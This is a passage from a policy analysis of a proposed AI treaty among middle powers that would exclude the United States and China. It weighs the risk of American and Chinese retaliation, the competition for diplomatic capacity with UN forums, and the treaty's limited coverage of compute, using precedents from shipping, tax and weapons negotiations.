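China has publicly complained about who gets to write the rules for AI. At the UN in September 2025, its delegates called for every country to have a seat so that AI governance would not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes China's preference for the UN partly to self-interest, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. A Chinese position paper from July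 2026, quoted by ChinaTechNews, says all countries have the right to choose their own path of digital development.

China would have trouble objecting to a treaty that binds only its members under these principles. If Brazil and Japan agree on testing rules for their own territory, they are exercising the sovereignty that Beijing says it defends. But a treaty under which Europe, Japan and South Korea withheld chipmaking equipment from China would look almost exactly like the fenced-off club that Ma described. Chinese officials might well treat it as an extension of American export controls, even though it also targeted the United States. Bringing in India, Brazil and Indonesia would answer the complaint about wealthy nations, but China would still be shut out.

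China's principles also don't reliably predict its conduct. Sources told the South China Morning Post that both China and the United States had pressed South-East Asian governments to join their AI groupings, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026). At a summit in February 2026, China, like the United States, declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about a third of the attending countries supported (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

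China has punished single countries for much less than joining a treaty. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and obstructed imports of coal, lobster and other goods. Australia did not withdraw the call. Its coal and barley exporters found other buyers for much of what they had sold to China, though winemakers found this harder. China had removed nearly all the barriers by the end of 2024. The episode suggests that China would be willing to retaliate against a coalition's members, and that a fairly rich country can withstand the pressure.

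### Agreements that Washington tried to stop

The mildest American effort was against the nuclear ban treaty. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of the 50 it needed to take effect, the US government wrote to states that had joined. According to the Associated Press, which obtained the letter, the government acknowledged their sovereign right to ratify but told them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. None withdrew, Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification within days, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

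This does not show that small states ignore American pressure, because the published passages named no penalty and most of the recipients had no military alliance with Washington to lose. Sweden had more at stake. In 2017 Svenska Dagbladet reported that James Mattis, then US defence secretary, had warned the Swedish government that signing the treaty could damage defence cooperation. Sweden did not sign, but its officials already had worries about that cooperation, so the warning may only have confirmed them.

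Washington went much further over shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates ships, had drafted a Net-Zero Framework that would set a fuel standard and put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, before the later reversal, its members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 (Schuler's *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (2025)). The United States had walked out of that meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August it told governments to reject the deal or face higher tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port charges (SWZ Maritime's *IMO postpones decision on shipping's Net-Zero Framework* (2025)). On the eve of the October meeting it added sanctions and promised to use these measures against countries that sponsored a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations" (Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework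 for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*).

Adopting the framework needed a two-thirds majority, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the talks for a year. Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports that the motion passed on 17 October 2025 by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Of the states that voted yes or no, 80% had backed the draft in April, and only 46% opposed the delay in October. These figures are not strictly comparable because the motions were different, but Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) confirms that some states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay.

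The threats were only part of the reason. Oil producers disliked the framework anyway, and some governments worried about how much discretion it would give the IMO's staff (King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*). But the threats were specific and came between the two votes, and the United States stopped the framework without having to impose all the penalties it had listed.

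Since the delay, the members have moved toward a weaker agreement. In early September 2026 the framework survived a round of talks largely intact, despite an American push to weaken it (Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But on 4 December the members ended another meeting without adopting it. They agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the measures they had approved in 2025. Negotiations on it start in April, and the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a result won at the expense of unity would make later work harder (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face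 hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Most countries still supported the framework's core design, as the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes, but a determined minority was able to block its adoption.

The third case is the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States under President Biden, agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a company's home country taxed it too lightly, other countries could collect the difference. Trump declared on his first day back in office that the deal had no force in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that the press called the "revenge tax". It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose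 taxes the US government considered unfair. The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let a foreign country tax profits earned outside its borders, and Congress dropped the clause. The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption in January 2026.

The governments conceded only the part of the system that reached beyond their own territory. They can still charge a 15% minimum tax on what American companies earn inside their borders. An AI coalition that combined rules for its own markets with penalties for American conduct inside the United States might likewise keep the rules but lose the penalties. Washington would attack the penalties first, and members would find them the easiest part to give up.

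American pressure also threatens rules that apply only within a country's own market, especially if the country is alone. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American firms. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The EU made trade concessions to Washington that year, but it kept the Act and now enforces it against ChatGPT, as Stan notes. The European market is much larger than Canada's, which probably explains much of the difference.

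These cases cannot show how likely retaliation is, because Washington retaliated in all of them, as it did when it sanctioned International Criminal Court judges. The United States also stayed out of the 1997 landmine ban, but it did not mount a comparable campaign of economic threats against the ban's members. Washington seems to have fought hardest against rules that would cost American companies money, as a serious AI treaty would.

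These cases also complicate the claim that a coalition treaty would cause retaliation. American officials threatened states over a tax agreement that the US government had helped to write, and over a climate measure in a UN body where the United States had a vote. Canada and the EU came under pressure over rules they had made themselves. A middle power that imposes costly obligations on American AI companies should therefore expect pressure with or without a treaty. A treaty adds to the risk if it leads governments to regulate companies they would otherwise have left alone, or if it adds sanctions that no member would have imposed by itself.

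### Pressure on one member at a time

In an online exchange about the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, a critic objected that it assumed members would bear retaliation together, when the United States could instead pressure them one at a time and make early defection attractive. A co-author agreed that the first version had not dealt with this problem and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. The co-author thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders really believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' existence, because pressure would easily overcome weaker motives.

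To see what sharing and penalties can each do, suppose ten equal countries form a coalition that gives each of them $10 billion a year in greater safety and influence. A superpower imposes tariffs on one member that cost it $30 billion a year and end if it leaves. Staying would cost that country a net $20 billion a year, while leaving would bring it no further gains or losses.

If one of ten treaty members gains $10 billion from staying but faces tariffs that cost it $30 billion, it loses $20 billion on balance, so it leaves. If the other nine compensate it so that all ten bear an equal share of the tariffs, each pays $3 billion. The targeted member then gains $7 billion by staying, so it remains.

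| Situation | Staying, $ billion a year | Leaving, $ billion a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target bears the tariffs alone | −20 | 0 | Leaves |
| Ten members share the cost | 7 | 0 | Stays |
| Target alone, with a 25 penalty for leaving | −20 | −25 | Stays |
| Cost shared, but the superpower offers 8 for leaving | 7 | 8 | Leaves |
| Cost shared, 8 offered, with a 2 penalty for leaving | 7 | 6 | Stays |
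| Superpower imposes the full tariffs on all ten | −20 | 0 | All leave |

A heavy penalty alone keeps a dissatisfied member from leaving, but it would also deter sensible governments from joining. A country that expected to face the tariffs alone would see that joining could leave it $20 billion a year worse off and that leaving would be expensive. Small penalties work better when members also share costs, and can then outweigh the kind of reward that Leicht expects a superpower to offer defectors.

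Sharing the cost of retaliation protects members when only some are targeted, but it doesn't reduce the total cost. In this example, the coalition holds as long as retaliation costs it less than $100 billion a year. Tariffs on all ten members would cost $300 billion and the coalition would collapse, though the superpower would also be fighting ten trade wars and paying more for ten countries' goods. When members leave, those who remain each pay a larger share. If only three were left to share the original $30 billion, each would pay $10 billion and get no net benefit, even if the treaty were still as valuable to them as it was with ten members.

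The harder problem is getting members to pay. Each of the nine would save $3 billion by letting the others compensate the target, so the treaty would need a fund with compulsory contributions, or countermeasures that start automatically. Some losses also cannot be shared. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and money from Brazil could not replace those forces.

### Cutting off models and chips

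Money also cannot easily replace access to American AI, and the June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's models shows how quickly a government can withdraw that access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. A hospital or ministry whose software relied on those models would have lost them at once, regardless of its government's position on AI treaties.

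Export controls on chips give Washington a slower kind of leverage, since chips already in a data centre keep working. RUSI reports that Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. Even Japan, which has a large electronics industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors for Noetra, its project to develop AI models for robots and factories. Brookings expects that even a middle-power effort limited to industrial AI could lead Washington to threaten new conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, or to use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

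Losing access to American models would matter less to a coalition that already planned to restrict AI services from non-members, as members would under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan. It would be more of a problem for a members-only treaty. Supporters such as Franklin expect American companies to accept the treaty's rules to keep their customers in member countries, but that would not work if the US government barred the companies from serving those customers.

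A cut-off would also hurt the United States. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. His government wants the rest of the world to build on American technology, and shutting out a group of large economies would send them looking for alternatives. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think improvised American decisions about access were already undermining that effort, just as cheap Chinese models were getting harder to ignore. Many of those models have open weights, so users can download and run them on their own machines, where no government can switch them off. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, so the next generation may not be available on the same terms.

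The American AI industry, in turn, depends on European, Japanese and South Korean companies for lithography machines, specialised materials and memory chips. Brookings advises middle powers not to use this dependence as a weapon, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would use it as one, through export restrictions. These would give members a way to hit back, but would also make retaliation much more likely.

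### Would they become less willing to accept limits?

Supporters of a coalition argue that the American position has little room to harden. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 and attacked "burdensome" international rules in its AI Action Plan that July. CSIS traces this position to a belief that global governance would slow innovation and give China influence, and to doubts about catastrophic risk. None of these reasons depends on what middle powers do. An election was enough to reverse American policy, since the previous administration had backed the Bletchley declaration and signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

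The reply is right about how the current position came about, but it is weaker as a prediction. An election could reverse the policy again, and a coalition's sanctions might still be in force when a friendlier administration took office. A government that rejects foreign rules may also still be open to domestic ones, as the September accord with AI companies suggests, or to a direct deal with China. A clumsy treaty could put those domestic rules or that deal at risk.

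Leicht thinks safety organisations have already done damage of this kind by announcing plans to constrain the United States from outside. American statements since late 2025 show no sign of it. Kratsios used nearly the same words in February 2026 as in September 2025, and in February his government signed the summit declaration. But this is weak evidence of what a real treaty would do, because no government had adopted the Conjecture and ControlAI plan and there is little reason to think it worried senior officials in Washington.

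The shipping dispute is better evidence for Leicht's view. American officials called the framework a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organisation" and a European neocolonial project. They could easily say the same of an AI treaty written in Brussels, Ottawa and Tokyo. A senator who wanted to turn the September accord into law might then have to explain that the idea did not come from abroad.

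Washington's next moves in the shipping talks fit the theory less well. It walked out in April 2025 but was back by December 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) describes the proposal it brought, a voluntary scheme to reward cleaner fuels. It still rejected any compulsory price on emissions, so it had not moved far, and a government that has just blocked a rule has little need to harden its position.

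An older dispute provoked both superpowers but still led to an agreement. In 2012 the EU began making foreign airlines pay for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to stop American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. A year later the UN's aviation body agreed to develop a global scheme, which it adopted in 2016 with American and Chinese support. The scheme is much weaker than the European rule, since it mainly requires airlines to offset growth in their emissions. But both superpowers remained willing to accept some limit, and the fear that Europe would bring back its charge helped keep the talks going.

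Even if it caused no offence, a coercive AI treaty could make later limits harder to agree by encouraging the United States and China to build separate chip industries. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, China put more money and political effort into making its own. If a coalition withheld equipment and materials from both superpowers, both would have reason to build supply chains that it could not interrupt. MIRI's draft agreement relies on tracking AI chips, which is practical partly because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. If each country had its own largely self-sufficient chip industry, inspectors under any later agreement would have more factories to watch and fewer outside suppliers whose records they could check.

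## Would it draw effort away from forums that include both powers?

Critics argue that a treaty without the United States and China would draw attention away from forums that include both, because most governments employ few AI negotiators. Supporters of the treaty expect the two powers to take those forums more seriously once other states can act without them. Both effects could occur in the same negotiation.

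### How a treaty outside changes the talks inside

A small foreign ministry may have only one official who follows AI, and that official cannot work on UN business while at a treaty conference. The UN would lose more than staff time, because the states that volunteer for a coalition are the ones that most want rules. If they send junior staff to the UN, or nobody, the other delegations, which on average care less about rules, will probably agree on a weaker text.

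The supporters' argument depends on the outside option, meaning what a negotiator can do if the talks fail. Under a consensus rule, a state loses nothing by blocking a text if the result is that no rules exist anywhere. But if the other states would then write stricter rules that its companies or allies must follow, a government that would have refused everything may accept some rules. This works only if the other states' treaty would affect that government and it believes they will go ahead.

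An outside treaty also changes what its own members will accept. Suppose negotiators could rate rules from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban):

| Situation | Most that a superpower accepts | Least that the keenest states accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside treaty | 3 | Anything above 0 | Up to 3 |
| Outside treaty, flexible members | 5 | Anything above 0 | Up to 5 |
| Outside treaty, demanding members | 5 | 6 | None |

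In this example, the superpower moves from 3 to 5 to head off a stricter treaty. If the treaty's members still prefer any rule to none, the range of possible deals widens, though they need good negotiators at the inclusive talks to get a 5 instead of a 1. If they now reject anything below 6 because a weaker text would seem to approve what they have banned, the talks fail.

### Too few diplomats for too many meetings

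Small states have little capacity to spare. Many of their missions in Geneva have only a handful of diplomats to cover trade, health, human rights and disarmament, and the Commonwealth runs a shared office there for members that would struggle to afford their own. AI has added a lot to their work. Tanner and colleagues describe a run of meetings that filled about six weeks of 2026:

| Dates | Meeting | Place |
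|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
| 6–10 July | World Summit on the Information Society Forum | Geneva |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good Global Summit | Geneva |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference | Shanghai |
| 23–25 July | Digital and AI meetings of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum | China |

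Japan belongs to the G7, Pax Silica and APEC, so it could have sent officials to all seven meetings. One person trying to attend them all would have been busy on 17 of the 41 days, and three of the meetings overlapped in Geneva on 7 July.

Treaty talks could easily take longer than this whole summer round. The nuclear ban took about four weeks to negotiate in 2017. In October 2026, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of talks on autonomous weapons in a single year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

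Money is also short. The UN's regular budget fell from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, and the UN cut well over 2,000 posts. A coalition treaty could compete for voluntary donations and for the travel money of ministries that are also making cuts. It would not take money directly from the UN's regular budget, because members owe their contributions whatever else they pay for.

How much this matters depends on who joins. Britain, Japan, Canada and Brazil have large diplomatic services and could staff talks on a coalition treaty alongside the UN talks. But if India stayed out, the Conjecture and ControlAI plan would have to rely on many countries with tiny ministries.

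Few of those countries would stop attending the UN Dialogue, which meets for two days a year. They would be more likely to cut back on preparation. The 2026 session followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group in those consultations to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments that care most about safety are therefore probably a minority in the Dialogue, and it would be weaker if even a few of them lost interest.

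### What the inclusive forums have produced

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI by consensus. The Dialogue was the first AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together. The United States took part at a working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue's main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and make their technical rules more compatible. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but accepts that it cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

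The panel has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its preliminary report warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Governments were supposed to decide what to do about such findings at the Dialogue, but its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments extend that mandate, the panel will still be writing reports after the Dialogue has stopped meeting.

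A coalition treaty could most clearly take attention from important work if talks began in early 2027, because they would compete with preparations for the New York session and with any effort to renew the Dialogue. Renewal would not need much effort, though, because the General Assembly can decide by majority vote, and the coalition's members could vote for it while negotiating elsewhere. Chatham House sees another danger in the change of UN Secretary-General at the end of 2026, because the successor could give the Dialogue less priority, though not abolish it.

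The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration of February 2026. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, counts 86 endorsing countries, compared with 58 for the Paris summit's statement, which China also signed. Nawar thinks Washington rejected the Paris statement because it might have led to supranational constraints, and accepted the Delhi declaration because it carried no such risk. If so, more diplomats would not have made the declaration stronger, because the United States would not have signed a stronger one.

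Support for a series of summits on military AI fell even without a rival treaty. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two documents, in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 endorsed the third, in February 2026. The United States and China both declined to endorse the third, and they sent much smaller delegations to that summit, in Spain, than they had in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, link the drop in endorsements to governments' uncertainty about their relations with Washington. Other states became warier of signing as the two powers lost interest. Middle powers started the series and have hosted every summit, and Horowitz and Kahn advise them to continue regardless of how much the United States and China take part.

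### Can anyone be distracted from stalled talks?

Supporters of a coalition can reply that it would not draw effort away from talks that are already stalled. Defenders of the nuclear ban could make the same argument about its effect on the test-ban treaty.

The reply is convincing where a veto has stopped the talks. If the United States refuses to discuss binding limits, a few more diplomats from a country like New Zealand will not change its position, so little is lost if they work on something else.

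This argument is much less convincing for work that depends more on time and expertise than on anyone's permission. At the Geneva session, Costa Rica suggested that governments aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report AI incidents. No superpower has much reason to block such an agreement, but it needs the same specialists who would draft a coalition treaty. Some of their work would serve both purposes, since a coalition would also have to define an AI incident, but work on inspections or sanctions would serve only the treaty.

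Stalled talks may also restart after an election or an accident, and a country that has kept a specialist involved will be better prepared when they do. This is a reason to keep one person at the talks, but a weak reason to keep everyone there for years.

Chatham House is more hopeful about small groups, which it thinks can prevent gridlock and help wider talks. But its examples are countries pooling computing resources or agreeing on standards for watermarking AI content, which neither the United States nor China has strong reason to resist. A treaty that restricted American and Chinese companies would be a harder test of this view, because both governments would have more reason to oppose it.

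### A protocol that failed after the ban

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) provides better evidence because its members have tried working both within it and outside it. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each binding only on states that ratify it. The United States, Russia and China are all members, and members make decisions by consensus. States that wanted stricter rules had already gone outside the CCW once, to negotiate the 1997 landmine ban.

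They did so again over cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later. SIPRI's *Conventional Arms Control* records that in October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiating a binding agreement inside the CCW. The proposal failed, and Norway launched separate talks, the Oslo process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

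*Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, reports that the United States reacted to the Oslo process in 2007 by reversing its position and calling for negotiations inside the CCW, as the outside-option argument predicts. But it also reports that most CCW members were concentrating on Oslo, and that work in the CCW made little progress from 2007 to 2009. This is much better evidence of lost attention than anything in the record of the nuclear ban. Still, the CCW had not been achieving much on cluster munitions before Norway acted, so the Oslo process may have done it little harm.

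Work picked up in 2010 under a Philippine chair, Jesus Domingo, and a draft protocol reached the CCW's review conference in November 2011. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, restricted newer ones, and banned transfers of any that lacked a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. States could have kept using newer munitions without safeguards for up to 12 years after ratifying.

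Spector (2011), the head of the American delegation, argued in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* that this was the only chance to bind the states that mattered most. Major users and producers outside the ban, Spector told the conference, held 85 to 90% of the world's stockpiles. The protocol was meant to bind these states, but it would not have banned all of their weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) objected that the deal would authorise the use of the vast majority of their arsenals. Spector replied in effect that the rule on safeguards would eventually prohibit most of the American weapons still in operation. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since that rule could take 12 years to take effect.

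Nobody outside the governments involved could check the 85 to 90% figure. Docherty (2011), speaking for Human Rights Watch eight months earlier, noted that the United States was the only CCW member outside the ban to have disclosed its stockpile, which held nearly 730 million submunitions. Spector said the 1980 rule would cover more than 2 million of over 6 million American cluster munitions, containing more than 100 million submunitions. Submunitions do the killing, and on those figures the rule would have removed only about a seventh of them, though it would have removed about a third of the American cluster munitions.

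The ban's supporters had several reasons to refuse the draft protocol. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* quotes Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of arms control, who said they were being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use" of weapons they had outlawed. Norway's delegate said that 90% of victims were civilians, regardless of when the weapon was made. Human Rights Watch warned that states had never before agreed to a weaker instrument after a stronger one on the same subject. Arms Control Association's *Too Little, Too Late* argues that adopting the protocol would conflict with Article 21 of the ban, which obliges members to promote its norms.

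Later events weakened another of the opponents' arguments, that the protocol would change little because American policy already met or exceeded most of its standards. The Pentagon had promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that failed more than 1% of the time, but it dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine. If the United States had ratified the protocol, the ban on transferring weapons without safeguards might have blocked these shipments.

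By the last day, more than 50 of the CCW's 114 members had voiced opposition to the cluster munitions protocol, and it failed. Kimball's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* cites early reports that the CCW adopted no mandate for further work on these weapons.

The ban's members took part in the talks, and Austria, Mexico and Norway had submitted their own draft, though it left out many of the binding duties in the chair's text. They opposed the protocol because joining the ban had raised the minimum they would accept, as in the last row of the table of possible deals. A coalition AI treaty could therefore lead its members to block a weaker agreement in a consensus forum, even if they had plenty of diplomats.

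But some of the ban's members were flexible. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the chair's text, and Ireland's government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had seen value in binding the states outside the ban if the protocol was compatible with the ban. Pakistan, which produces cluster munitions and never joined the ban, was also an obstacle. It called the 1980 cut-off arbitrary and discriminatory, and could have blocked the text by itself.

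The failure is also weak evidence that the ban left the world worse off. The United States supported negotiations in the CCW only after Norway had started its own, so without the ban there would probably have been no draft protocol to reject. By November 2011, 111 countries had signed or ratified the ban, including former users and producers such as Britain, France and Germany. Losing the protocol was a real setback compared with a world in which the ban existed and its members were more accommodating, but probably not compared with one in which nobody had left the CCW.

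An agreement between the United States and China would be less vulnerable to this kind of opposition. If the two countries offered to cap AI training at ten times a coalition's limit, the coalition's members could block the offer in a consensus forum, but the two could still sign their own agreement. The cluster munitions producers could also have made a separate treaty after 2011, but they did not, which suggests that they valued the approval Kmentt refused to give.

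### Autonomous weapons, where the keenest states stayed

In 2014, CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. From 2023 an expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate" parts of an instrument, but the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The states that most wanted a treaty kept working inside the CCW throughout.

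They also used the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The Assembly could have opened treaty talks itself, as it did for the nuclear ban, but it sent the question back to the CCW, where the United States and Russia could block it.

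By then, seven supporters (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had asked for a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat in charge of the subject at the coming review conference, proposed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with new threats.

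The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate then shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. By Friday the text used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

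Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same result. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States argued for voluntary norms and Russia said the existing laws of war were enough.

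In this case, the keenest states stayed for more than a decade and brought many allies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inclusive forums fail because such states leave. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The keenest states had no way around the veto, and more attention would not have given them one.

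The outcome also fits the outside-option argument. When the United States changed course on cluster munitions in 2007, Norway had already begun separate talks. In 2026 the majority could threaten Russia and the United States with little more than a loss of confidence in the CCW, and it made nearly all the concessions. But the cases also differ in other ways, because Russia was fighting a war in which both sides were rapidly developing drones, and autonomous weapons could bring future advantages that ageing cluster bombs did not. Even a credible rival process might not have changed Russia's position.

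The case for staying is that these countries are developing the weapons, and a treaty without them would leave their arsenals untouched. The new mandate also has an end date, and the instrument could still become a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favourably. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

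Those who want to leave argue that Russia and the United States can veto a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026. The CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to act elsewhere. Beatrice Fihn, the former ICAN director who founded Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

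Stop Killer Robots warned before the conference that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Talks that include both powers can also divert effort, since 30 days of negotiations that one government can veto take up the time of diplomats who might have written something elsewhere.

States can leave the CCW without excluding the United States and China. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed the treaty that September but never ratified it and later renounced it. China joined in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take the same route with the expert group's text if Russia or the United States blocks it in 2028. They would need to keep enough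 people in the group until then to produce a text worth adopting.

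## Would it make people feel safer than they are?

A treaty can do harm if the public or officials believe it controls more of AI development than it does, and therefore press less hard for stronger measures. But most people never hear of most treaties, and those who hear of this one may see at once that the United States and China are missing. Others may overestimate the treaty and still want stronger measures. Even if people do press less hard, this does no harm if their pressure was having no effect.

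On the day the nuclear ban took effect in 2021, John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat who had been chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, argued that it would make people feel safer than they were. In *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary republished by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a disarmament group, he called it "wrong and harmful" to claim that the treaty made nuclear weapons illegal, because this distracted people from growing nuclear risks. Campaigners also said that the ban closed a gap in the law, since treaties already prohibited chemical and biological weapons. Tilemann thought this falsely implied "job done". The main owners of chemical and biological weapons had helped to negotiate those treaties, which, unlike the ban, quickly led to the destruction of stocks.

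He gives no example of anyone who was deceived. He reports that ICAN conceded the treaty would change nothing immediately, that another campaign group acknowledged it bound only the states that joined, and that early enthusiasm for it had faded. So his evidence is about how campaigners described the treaty, and he doesn't show what effect this had on their audience.

### How little a well-obeyed treaty could cover

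An AI treaty would leave plenty of room for this mistake, because having many members is very different from covering much of the technology. The nuclear ban has attracted about a hundred countries without covering any warheads. A coalition treaty would cover some AI hardware, but most of it is in the United States:

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
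| Power capacity of AI data centres expected by 2030 | 73% | 5% | 22% |

The 2025 estimates come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The forecast is from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) and relies on companies' disclosed expansion plans. Chinese companies probably disclose less, so the forecast may be too low for China and too high for everyone else.

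If all 191 other UN members joined a treaty limiting AI training on their own territory, and all fully complied, it would cover 10% of the world's AI supercomputing on 2025 figures. A realistic coalition would cover less, since even the United Kingdom is forecast to rank third in 2030 with under 3% of world capacity. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would cover about 90% as soon as the United States and China joined.

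The coalition's share of frontier training is probably even lower than 10%. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories use less than half of all AI computing power, so a country can host a lot of hardware without hosting any frontier training. In August 2026 the writer Dror Poleg charted the computing power used to train the models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it at the frontier.

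Countries also don't necessarily control the hardware they host. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that computing power is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews American and Chinese operators' investments in 775 data centres outside the United States. It finds only American operators in 26 countries, only Chinese ones in eight, and both in five. A coalition member could enforce its laws in a Microsoft data centre on its territory, but Microsoft could move the work to Texas.

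If companies did that, the treaty's coverage would shrink even though every member was obeying it. Take 100 units of training worldwide, with 10 in member countries, and suppose the treaty prohibits 6 of those 10:

| What happens | Units in member countries | Units elsewhere | Members' share | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100 |
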